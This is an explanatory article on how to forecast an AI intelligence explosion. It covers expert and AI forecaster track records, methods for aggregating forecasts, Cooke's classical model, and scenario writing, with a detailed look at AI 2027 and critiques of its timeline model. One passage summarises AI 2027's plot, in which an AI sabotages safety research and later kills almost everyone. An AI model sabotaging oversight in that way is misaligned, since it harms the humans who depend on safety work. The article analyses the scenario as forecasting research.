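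Three of the AI Futures Project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called this acceleration "very unexpected" and moved their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. They judged the acceleration to be five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. However, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that benchmarks and other measurable quantities had been advancing at only about 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace. If METR is right, the group overestimated how fast the measurable trends would advance and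 underestimated their effect on research.

METR's estimate is too uncertain to score anyone's forecast against. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Whether an intelligence explosion happens also depends on decisions by governments and companies, which even the best technical forecasters have predicted less well. Nardo points out that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay wrongly expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines. AI 2027 predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another. A good record on benchmarks is thus a reason to trust someone's prediction of the next test score, but much weaker evidence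 that they can predict how quickly companies will get research from high-scoring models or whether a government will step in.

### AI forecasters

Organisers can now put the same questions to AI forecasters, which are usually general-purpose language models inside programs that make them search for evidence, divide the question into parts and combine several estimates. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It estimated the probability at 7% and cited 212 sources, taking five minutes and costing $8. Another company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

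AI forecasters have become more accurate quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters outscored bots on the forecasting site Metaculus in four successive quarters up to mid-2025. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, still found superforecasters modestly ahead of the best language model, which had a Brier score of 0.101. By November 2026, according to Alexander, specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on ordinary questions, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind.

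Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test. As Epoch AI explains, it asks only about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates others from databases of prices, conflicts and economic statistics. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

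The humans made their forecasts in 2024, and the Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare these with AI forecasts on newer questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which supplies superforecasters, objects that this measures improving AI systems against a human baseline that hasn't been updated. The Institute accepts that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

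*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compares the scores of ForecastBench's entrants on market questions with the score from copying the current market price, which entrants are given. By 11 August, 442 entrants had done worse than copying the price, and none had clearly beaten it after correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median hadn't either, so this does not show that people are better. Most questions about automated AI research have no busy market to copy from, and skill at adjusting a good price may be of little use there.

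Even so, AI forecasters could do several things for a panel that people cannot. Organisers could test ten wordings of a question on an AI forecaster before showing any to experts, and drop those that change the answer. They could repeat a survey every week. At $8 a question, they could also have an AI forecast all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors for about $8,000. Organisers should report AI forecasts separately from the experts' and not count a hundred runs of one model as a hundred opinions, since the runs share nearly all their errors.

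Conditional questions are still a weak point for AI. The specialists Alexander consulted thought it was still worse at them than top superforecasters, but expected gradual improvement. They would not guess how it compared with an average clever person.

Nobody yet knows how well AI systems forecast the distant future. ForecastBench can rank a system 50 days after it enters, so the record so far consists largely of short-range questions. An AI system's estimate for 2040 is no better supported by a track record than a person's.

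AI progress is hard to forecast even over short periods. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and by November it had solved one. Events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, so that miss alone is weak evidence of bias. Repeated underestimates are harder to attribute to luck, though some specialists still doubt that they need another explanation. If AI forecasters share the human tendency to underestimate AI progress, adding them to a panel would make its forecasts look more certain without making them more accurate.

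## Combining forecasts that differ by orders of magnitude

Organisers usually combine a panel's forecasts into one figure, a step known as aggregation. The choice of formula hardly matters when all the answers lie between 40% and 60%. But one expert may put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 0.1% and another at 60%, and the formula can then determine whether the published figure looks alarming or negligible.

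### One panel and five formulas

Suppose five experts estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion by some date as 0.1%, 0.5%, 8%, 20% and 60%. In the formulas below, p₁ to pₙ are the estimates of n people.

The mean of the five experts' forecasts, (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n, is 17.7%. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each of several common formulas gives exactly the right probability. The mean is exactly right when the forecasts describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. If each expert has a different theory of how AI research works, and each theory is equally likely to be true, the probability of an explosion is 17.7%.

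The median, or middle answer, is 8%. It would still be 8% if the most worried expert had said 9% instead of 60%. A trimmed mean leaves out the k highest and k lowest answers and averages the rest. With k = 1, it is the average of 0.5%, 8% and 20%, or 9.5%. Both methods suit a panel whose extreme answers probably come from carelessness or misreading. But on automated AI research, the person with the most extreme answer may be the only one who has seen a company's unpublished results.

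The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25. The combined odds are O = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the combined probability is O / (1 + O). For this panel, O is about 0.044 and the probability is 4.2%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that this amounts to taking the ordinary average of the experts' log-odds, a scale on which the step from 1% to 0.1% is as large as the step from 50% to 91%. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the result as an average of the experts' evidence. The method therefore suits people who have seen much the same evidence but overestimate or underestimate its strength. It fails if anyone answers 0%, because the combined forecast is then 0% whatever the others answer.

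Extremising pushes a combined forecast away from 50% by raising its odds, O, to a power γ greater than 1. Converted back to a probability, the result is O^γ / (1 + O^γ). With γ = 2, the panel's 4.2% becomes 0.2%. This assumes that each expert has evidence the others lack, so the group knows more than any member and ought to be more confident. In an example from Tammet and colleagues, two forecasters start at 50%, and separate pieces of evidence take each of them to 80%. Someone who had both pieces should be 94% sure.

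| Method | All five experts | Without the 60% | Without the 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.7% | 7.2% | 22.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 9.5% | 4.3% | 14% |
| Median | 8% | 4.3% | 14% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.2% | 1.8% | 10.2% |
| Same, extremised (γ = 2) | 0.2% | 0.03% | 1.3% |

Removing any one expert changes the first four results by a factor of 2.5 at most. Switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds changes the answer by a factor of four, and switching to the extremised version changes it by a factor of about 90. An organiser who spends months recruiting experts and an afternoon choosing a formula may therefore have given more thought to the decision that affects the result less.

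The mean depends most on high answers, and the geometric mean of odds depends most on very low ones. If the most sceptical expert had said 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 2.7%. If the most worried expert had said 90% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to 23.7%, but the geometric mean of odds would rise only to 5.9%.

All five results are below 50%, so each implies that an explosion is unlikely. Tammet and colleagues warn that checking only which side of 50% a forecast falls on can hide large differences between formulas. A government that prepares for any disaster with a probability above 5% would prepare for an explosion under three of these results but not under the other two.

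When a question has more than two possible outcomes, such as slow, moderate and rapid progress, the geometric method multiplies the experts' probabilities for each outcome, takes the root and rescales the results to add up to 100%. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, one expert answers 60%, 36% and 4%, and another answers 75%, 5% and 20%. The geometric method gives 75%, 15% and 10%, while the mean gives 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%. Medians may not add up to 100%, so Murphy and colleagues report means for such questions in LEAP.

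### When extremising is justified

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites earlier proofs that the mean forecast is underconfident, meaning too close to 50%. One cause, according to *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, is that probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so random errors near either end tend to push the mean, but not the median, towards 50%.

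Tammet and colleagues also cite two studies in which extremising improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for a model of forecasters with different information, that a small amount of extremising is more likely to improve a combined forecast than to harm it. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) formally justifies preferring a fixed extremising factor to plain averaging, though for forecasts of quantities rather than probabilities. These results support using a modest factor when forecasters have different information, but they do not show that a factor of two is right for a panel on AI.

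The right factor depends on how much information the experts share. If the errors in their evidence are normally distributed and equal in size, with a correlation of ρ between any two experts, the correct γ is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). This is the same expression that gave the number of independent experts a panel is equivalent to. With five experts and a correlation of 0.5, γ is about 1.7 and the panel's forecast is 0.5%. If the experts have all read the same papers and make the same errors, γ is 1 and there is no reason to extremise. If their evidence is entirely separate, γ is 5 and the combined probability is about one in six million, which few people would believe when one of the experts answered 60%.

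Overconfidence also reduces the correct factor, γ. Tammet and colleagues show that if two people with separate evidence both overstate their log-odds by a factor of k, the correct γ is 2/k. If both double their log-odds, their overconfidence cancels the adjustment for separate evidence, and the plain geometric mean of their odds is exact. If they overstate by more than that, organisers should move the combined forecast towards 50%.

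Extremising away from 50% also assumes the experts would have said 50% before seeing any evidence. Few people would start there for an event without precedent. If the experts in the worked panel had all started at 1%, their evidence would on balance have raised their estimates. Doubling the distance from 1% on the log-odds scale turns the combined 4.2% into 16%, whereas doubling the distance from 50% turns it into 0.2%. The same factor can therefore raise or lower the forecast, depending on a starting point that nobody has agreed on. On this subject, organisers should use extremising to test how sensitive a result is, not to produce the headline figure.

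### Cooke's classical model

All these formulas treat every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model instead gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts do not.

For each seed question, the expert usually gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If bin k should contain a share bₖ and actually contains sₖ, the analyst calculates, over N seed questions:

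T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / bₖ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. Suppose Dev and Ella each answer ten seed questions. Five of the true values fall in each of Dev's two middle bins, so his T is 2.1 and his score is 0.55. For Ella, three true values fall below her range, three fall above it, and two fall in each middle bin, so her T is about 15 and her score is about 0.002.

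Well-calibrated experts can still be unhelpful if their ranges are very wide, so an information score measures how concentrated each expert's distributions are compared with an even spread over the plausible values. Each expert's weight is the product of their calibration and information scores, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. Analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. If Dev and Ella were equally informative, Dev would get about 300 times Ella's weight even without a cut-off. The final forecast is a weighted mean of the experts' distributions.

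Analysts can test the method by setting the weights with some of the seed questions and scoring the combined forecast on the rest. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) found that performance weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts and found that performance weights did better in 42. The gain came from narrower ranges, while calibration was slightly worse than with equal weights.

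Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in skill or only in luck. They repeatedly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. If luck explained the differences, about two or three of the 49 panels should have had a higher average calibration score than 95% of their shuffled versions, but twenty did. About three-quarters of the experts did so badly that a standard statistical test would reject their probabilities, so weighting experts equally gives most of the influence to people with poor calibration.

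Cooke helped to write both studies, and the comparisons use the same two scores that set the weights. Colson and Cooke report an earlier, more independent check by other researchers, in which true values were closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equally weighted one in 74% of out-of-sample predictions. But they also report an early reanalysis by Robert Clemen in which performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance.

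The weights can be very unstable. In one study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

Seed questions that share a cause are another problem, because the score assumes that they are independent. If an unexpected recession moves ten economic figures at once, a well-calibrated expert may miss all ten. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found in simulations that the usual score could reject up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should reject 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions held about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The combined forecasts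 in the simulations did not get worse, though, because most of the experts who were given less weight were badly calibrated.

### Seed questions for automated AI research

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes calibrating experts' judgements against known outcomes as a key unresolved challenge. It notes that ForecastBench and similar efforts have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most to AI risk. An organiser would therefore have to write new seed questions, which have known answers and are used to calibrate experts. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding even in fields where suitable data are easier to find.

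Old forecasts are one possible source of questions for scoring experts. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2030. A quarter said 10% or less, and a quarter said 50% or more. Alexander reports that AI had solved one by November 2026, so organisers can now compare the panellists' answers with the outcome. They cannot use the question to score new experts, who already know the answer. It also doesn't suit Cooke's method, because it was a yes-or-no question and his scores need percentiles for a quantity. LEAP's forecasts of benchmark scores fit the method better. The Forecasting Research Institute has said it wants to find the people who were most accurate on such questions and see what they believe about other topics.

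Benchmark scores mostly rise together when a better model appears. Calleo calculates that if the correlation between any two seed questions is at least 0.25, any number of them are worth at most about 15 independent ones. Twenty benchmark questions about the same year may therefore be a weak test of forecasters and could reward those who happened to be right about one model.

Questions about unpublished experiments would make better seeds because they can address the points on which experts disagree. A company could take a set of training improvements, each discovered on a small model, and ask by what percentage they reduced the cost of training a large one. The answer bears directly on whether AI researchers would need ever larger experiments. The company could also ask how long engineers took to finish a set of tasks with and without AI, or what share of an AI agent's proposed experiments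 its human supervisors thought worth running. It would have to hide the results from the panel and exclude its own staff, who may have seen them.

Even good seed questions of this kind would test knowledge of today's AI research. No study has shown that the people who answer them best would also make the best forecasts about a form of research that doesn't exist yet. Organisers could publish a performance-weighted forecast beside the equally weighted one, but a handful of seed questions would be too little evidence to justify giving most of a panel little or no weight. A more modest use of such questions is to train experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives its experts simple calibration exercises, because specialists may have little practice in estimating probabilities.

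### Combining dates

Forecasts of dates and quantities also require a choice between averaging people's percentiles and averaging their whole distributions. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely.

The same thing happens with dates. Suppose one expert expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2028 (90% range 2027 to 2030) and another expects it in 2050 (90% range 2040 to 2070). Averaging their medians gives 2039, although neither thinks it likely to arrive between 2031 and 2039. Averaging the distributions means taking the mean of the two experts' probabilities that the system exists by each year. The combined forecast gives a 25% chance by 2028, about 50% throughout the 2030s and 75% by 2050. Its median could be almost anywhere in the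 2030s, so the organiser should publish the probabilities for several years rather than a single date.

Colson and Cooke report that in 18 of 33 studies, averaging experts' percentiles produced forecasts that a standard test would reject as inaccurate. Averaging percentiles also predicts single values less accurately than averaging whole distributions. In one study that Cooke and colleagues examined, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Across 570 predictions, errors from averaging medians were typically 1.46 times as large as those from averaging distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those from averaging them with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came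 from collecting and combining whole distributions, which needs no seed questions.

Some experts answer that the event will never happen. Suppose five experts give 2029, 2032, 2040, 2060 and "never". The mean is 2040 if the organiser leaves out the "never", 2052 if they record it as 2100, and 2232 if they record it as 3000. The median is 2040 for any late date the organiser picks, but falls to 2036 if they leave the answer out. Dropping people who say "never" makes the panel look more confident of an early date than it is.

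It is better to ask separately whether the event will happen and, if so, when, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for AGI. If q is a person's probability that the event happens before 2100, and G(t) is their probability that it happens by year t given that it happens before 2100, organisers can average q × G(t) across the panel for each year. Someone who gives q = 2% then counts as much as anyone else, without having to invent a date. Asking for q also shows whether "never" meant 0%, 2% or "not in my lifetime".

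### Uncertainty and disagreement in LEAP

A wide combined distribution can mean that every expert is unsure, or that each is sure of something different. Murphy and colleagues separated the two for LEAP's questions about quantities. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile, and averaged the curves. The variance of the result, a measure of its spread, has two parts:

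total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Across all the questions, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between people for 51%. If the experts came to agree on the average outcome but stayed as unsure as before, the standard deviation would fall by only about 30%, because it is the square root of the variance. A survey that collects only each person's best guess misses roughly half the variance, and so does a planner who consults one expert, even if the planner records that expert's whole range.

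The proportions varied between groups and questions. Among members of the public, individual uncertainty accounted for only 37%. Among experts forecasting the share of American working hours that AI will assist in 2030, it accounted for 53%. The middle half of the combined distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, while the experts' median 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%.

The split is less certain than these figures suggest, because the fitted curves extrapolate what people believe below their 25th percentile and above their 75th. Murphy and colleagues also warn that the combined distribution may not be the most accurate forecast, because the mean is underconfident. The questions were mostly about the adoption and effects of AI. Disagreement could account for a larger share in forecasts of an intelligence explosion, where experts disagree about how research works.

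### Whether to publish a single number

When a panel splits into camps, a combined figure may match nobody's view, and it depends heavily on how many people from each camp took part. If two more experts joined the worked panel and both said 0.5%, the mean would fall from 17.7% to 12.8%, but the median would fall from 8% to 0.5%, without any new evidence about AI. The medians in METR's small pilot could be fragile for the same reason. An organiser might therefore publish only the individual answers and the camps' reasons, so that readers don't mistake a result of who was recruited for a finding.

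The usual argument for combining forecasts is that decision-makers need a number and will pick their own if nobody supplies one. A minister who dislikes regulation can quote the expert who said 0.1%, a campaigner can quote the one who said 60%, and both would be citing a real answer from a respectable panel. Leaving the choice to readers passes the judgement about how to combine the answers to people who have more reason to want a particular result.

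The right formula can also depend on the decision. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $20 billion of damage if an explosion happened. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of an explosion is above 5%. If officials think each of the five experts is equally likely to have the right theory, they should average the damage that each expert would expect the preparations to prevent. That average is $3.5 billion, or 17.7% of $20 billion, so the mean probability is the right figure to use, even though no expert gave it. If the government used the geometric mean of odds instead, it would do nothing, although three of the five experts think the preparations are worth more than they cost.

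The reply makes a convincing case for producing a combined number, but not for publishing it alone. An organiser can choose one formula before seeing the answers, explain why its assumption fits the decision, and print the result alongside all the individual forecasts. When a panel splits into two camps, the most useful addition is the number of people in each camp who would support the decision. The case for a plan does not depend on the formula if both camps support it, but if only the worried camp does, it depends on how much weight the officials give that camp.

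## Written scenarios and their probabilities

Written scenarios are meant to describe what a combined probability leaves out, such as how an intelligence explosion would begin. Some writers describe several futures, without probabilities, so that planners can test their plans against each one. Others present a single future as a forecast.

### Futures for testing plans

The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous in the 1970s and still publishes sets of energy scenarios. A company can use such scenarios to check whether an investment would pay off in each future, and can reject one that would pay off in only a few without deciding which future is most likely.

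The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, applied the method to advanced AI in *The future of AI*, which contains five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. They differ mainly in whether automated AI research produces rapid progress and whether one dominant actor or several competitors control the most advanced AI. Suppose a government wants six months to test every leading model before its release. That would work in Plateau, where progress stalls. If automated research compressed years of progress into months, a company would build a far better model before the government had finished testing the previous one.

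CFG started from nine yes-or-no factors, such as whether AI can speed up AI research and development as a whole at least threefold. These factors have 512 possible combinations. CFG discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into scenarios. It considered assigning probabilities to the scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think through each one, not just the most probable.

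Readers cannot treat the number of scenarios of a given kind as a probability. The team dropped every combination without automated AI research that included an arms race between the United States and China or lacked a reliable way to give advanced AI its developers' goals. This removed three-quarters of the combinations without automated AI research. The team also left out the case in which powerful models can be downloaded but nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policy.

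Scenarios written without numerical probabilities still contain judgements about likelihood. For example, they may call a combination implausible, and CFG says in its summary that futures without disruption from AI are unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes similar judgements about three futures. The company doubts that progress will stall, thinks we are "likely heading into" a future in which AI does most of the development work while people set the direction, and calls full recursive self-improvement plausible. Nobody can score these statements, because "likely" could mean 55% or 90%.

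### Why a detailed story is less likely than it sounds

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An eleventh such step would cut it to about 9%. Yet the extra step may make the story more convincing by explaining how one event leads to another.

Judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone is a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. In a 1983 paper, they described a fictional woman, Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

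Professional forecasters made the same mistake about politics. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of them how likely the Soviet Union and the United States were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations that year. The average answer was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break, while those asked only about the break had to think of one themselves.

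Philip Tetlock found a related problem when experts worked through scenarios themselves. In experiments reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts considered different futures for countries, such as Quebec leaving Canada or staying. Imagining each future in detail raised the probability they gave it, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The effect was largest among experts who drew on many ideas instead of one big theory, because their open-mindedness made it easier to imagine how almost anything could happen. These experts were the better forecasters in the rest of Tetlock's research.

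Organisers can reduce how much scenarios distort forecasts by collecting forecasts before anyone reads a scenario, and by checking afterwards that the probabilities of competing outcomes still add up to 100%. They can also ask for frequencies, because people make the conjunction mistake much less often when they estimate how many cases out of 100 fit each description.

Writers who avoid unlikely events make the opposite error. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A realistic scenario therefore needs some surprises, even though any particular one probably won't happen.

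Supporters of scenarios reply that writing one exposes gaps in thinking that are easy to miss when giving only a probability. Someone can answer "20%" without considering what a government would do when it learned of the acceleration, but a scenario writer has to decide. CFG's first draft assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict. Its expert reviewers pointed out that the rivals might instead settle into a long stand-off, so CFG wrote both endings. These benefits don't depend on the story being probable, so the experiments on inflated probabilities don't refute them.

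### Writing AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, is the best-known scenario offered as a forecast. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result. They said their goal was predictive accuracy, and they offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

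In the story, AI agents almost fully automate coding at OpenBrain, a fictional leading AI company, in early 2027. China steals OpenBrain's model and closes most of its gap with the company. Over the rest of the year, AI also takes over the research, with each system helping to build a better one, and OpenBrain reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain pauses briefly and switches to a safer design, which turns out to work.

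The speed of the second half depends on automated research. It begins with a "superhuman coder", which *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines partly by number and speed. Using 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many of these AI agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Forethought's interviewees thought that a similar workforce might make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster. If superintelligence were ten years away at the old pace, a constant 20-fold speedup would bring it in six months, and a 2-fold speedup in five years. In AI 2027 the speedup keeps growing as the AI improves, so the whole process takes about a year.

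A slower process would change the politics too. The committee cares so much that China is a few months behind because a few months could determine who gets superintelligence.

According to AXRP's interview, the writers chose what they thought most likely for the main points, such as whether the AI would be misaligned (have goals its developers did not intend), and then filled in specifics they knew were improbable. Lifland recalls assigning a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the exact goals the AI develops. An error in that kind of detail is weak evidence against the scenario, but most of the later events would not happen if research were not automated.

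Writing the second ending revealed the kind of gap that scenario writing is meant to find. The team tried for some time to write a version that would end well even if a delay of two or three months was too short to make the AI safe. They could not find a realistic one, because it would have required more international cooperation than they thought plausible, so the published ending relies on luck.

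### The most likely year and the median

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction that AI would match or surpass humans in 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought this had a 50% chance of happening, were later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029, and there is a 70% chance that 2027 will end without AGI.

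A scenario's date can already lag behind its writers' forecasts when it is published. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the AI 2027 project began, but by publication it was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept the 2027 date partly because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and partly because changing it would have meant a lot of rewriting. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by co-author Scott Alexander, suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move more slowly about four times in five.

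In early 2026, several newspapers reported that AI 2027's authors had postponed their prediction. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the articles compared the old most likely year with new medians or with the output of a new model. The authors' forecasts had moved later, but by less than these comparisons suggested. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that by April both medians had moved about a year and a half earlier.

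### The dispute over the timeline model

In their supplement, Lifland and Jurkovic used two models to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler model extrapolated METR's time horizons. It started in 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years. Counting 2,000 working hours a year, that is 16.3 doublings, which would take about six years at a constant pace. But Lifland also gave a 45% probability to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then:

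4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

For 16.3 doublings, this comes to about three years. (Both figures leave out other parts of the model, including the further speed-up when AI helps with research.)

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, pointed out that this formula can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings the AI needs. The horizon becomes infinite at that point, wherever it started. If AI's starting horizon had been a million times shorter, the superhuman coder would have arrived only about seven months later. The limit depends heavily on the 10%, which the forecasters had estimated by judgement and which the original simulation never varied. With 5% the limit would be 90 months, and with 15% it would be 30.

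titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. Both fitted closely, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months. The data therefore could not show which curve was right.

Other objections concerned the presentation. For the more complex model, the supplement included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had entered by hand. A widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" did not come from the model.

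Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the graph was misleading, withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They thought the data were too sparse to settle the matter by extrapolation, so forecasters have to estimate some important factors by judgement. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to different views of how closely a model must match past data.

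Revisions in May 2025 moved Lifland's medians from 2027 to 2029 in the simpler model and from 2028 to 2030 in the complex one. Lifland and Jurkovic later disclosed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In their example, the speed-up at the halfway point should have been 1.87 but came out as 3.06. Correcting the bug would have moved the median by about nine months.

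The critique shows that the forecasters' own judgement determined too much of the result for the models to count as independent evidence for 2027, but not that this judgement was poor. Lifland's overall median for a superhuman coder had been 2030 from the start, later than either original model's estimate, partly to allow for mistakes of this kind.

### Behind schedule and ahead of it

AI 2027 contains enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade its accuracy. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they revised this to about 75%. An event the scenario placed 18 months after publication would arrive after 24 months at 75% of the predicted pace, and after almost 28 months at 65%.

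The average combines very different results. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario. AI's time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a central run of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on the faulty graph they had published, so whether it was on schedule depends on which curve counts as the prediction.

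The estimated pace also depended on the averaging method. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August, after dropping some expired predictions, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%.

In a November update that looked like a reversal, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress to calculate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. The scenario reaches that level five months later. Even their most bullish August forecast had put the chance of reaching it by November below 4%. They now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

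These results can all be true, because they describe different things:

| Result | What it describes |
|---|---|
| About 65%, later about 75% | The average pace of many measurable quantities since April 2025, compared with the scenario |
| Five months ahead | How much AI was speeding up AI progress in November 2026 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | A forecast of a future milestone, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown |

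As recently as August, however, the same group had judged that AI's effect on research was well behind schedule. METR's very uncertain estimate was the biggest reason their forecasts changed.

The new date also depends on how they extrapolate from that estimate. When they kept only the simulated futures in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. If the milestone arrives in 2027, the scenario will have been right about an important date, but that would be little evidence for its account of a stolen model or a committee vote.

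### Turning a branch into a test

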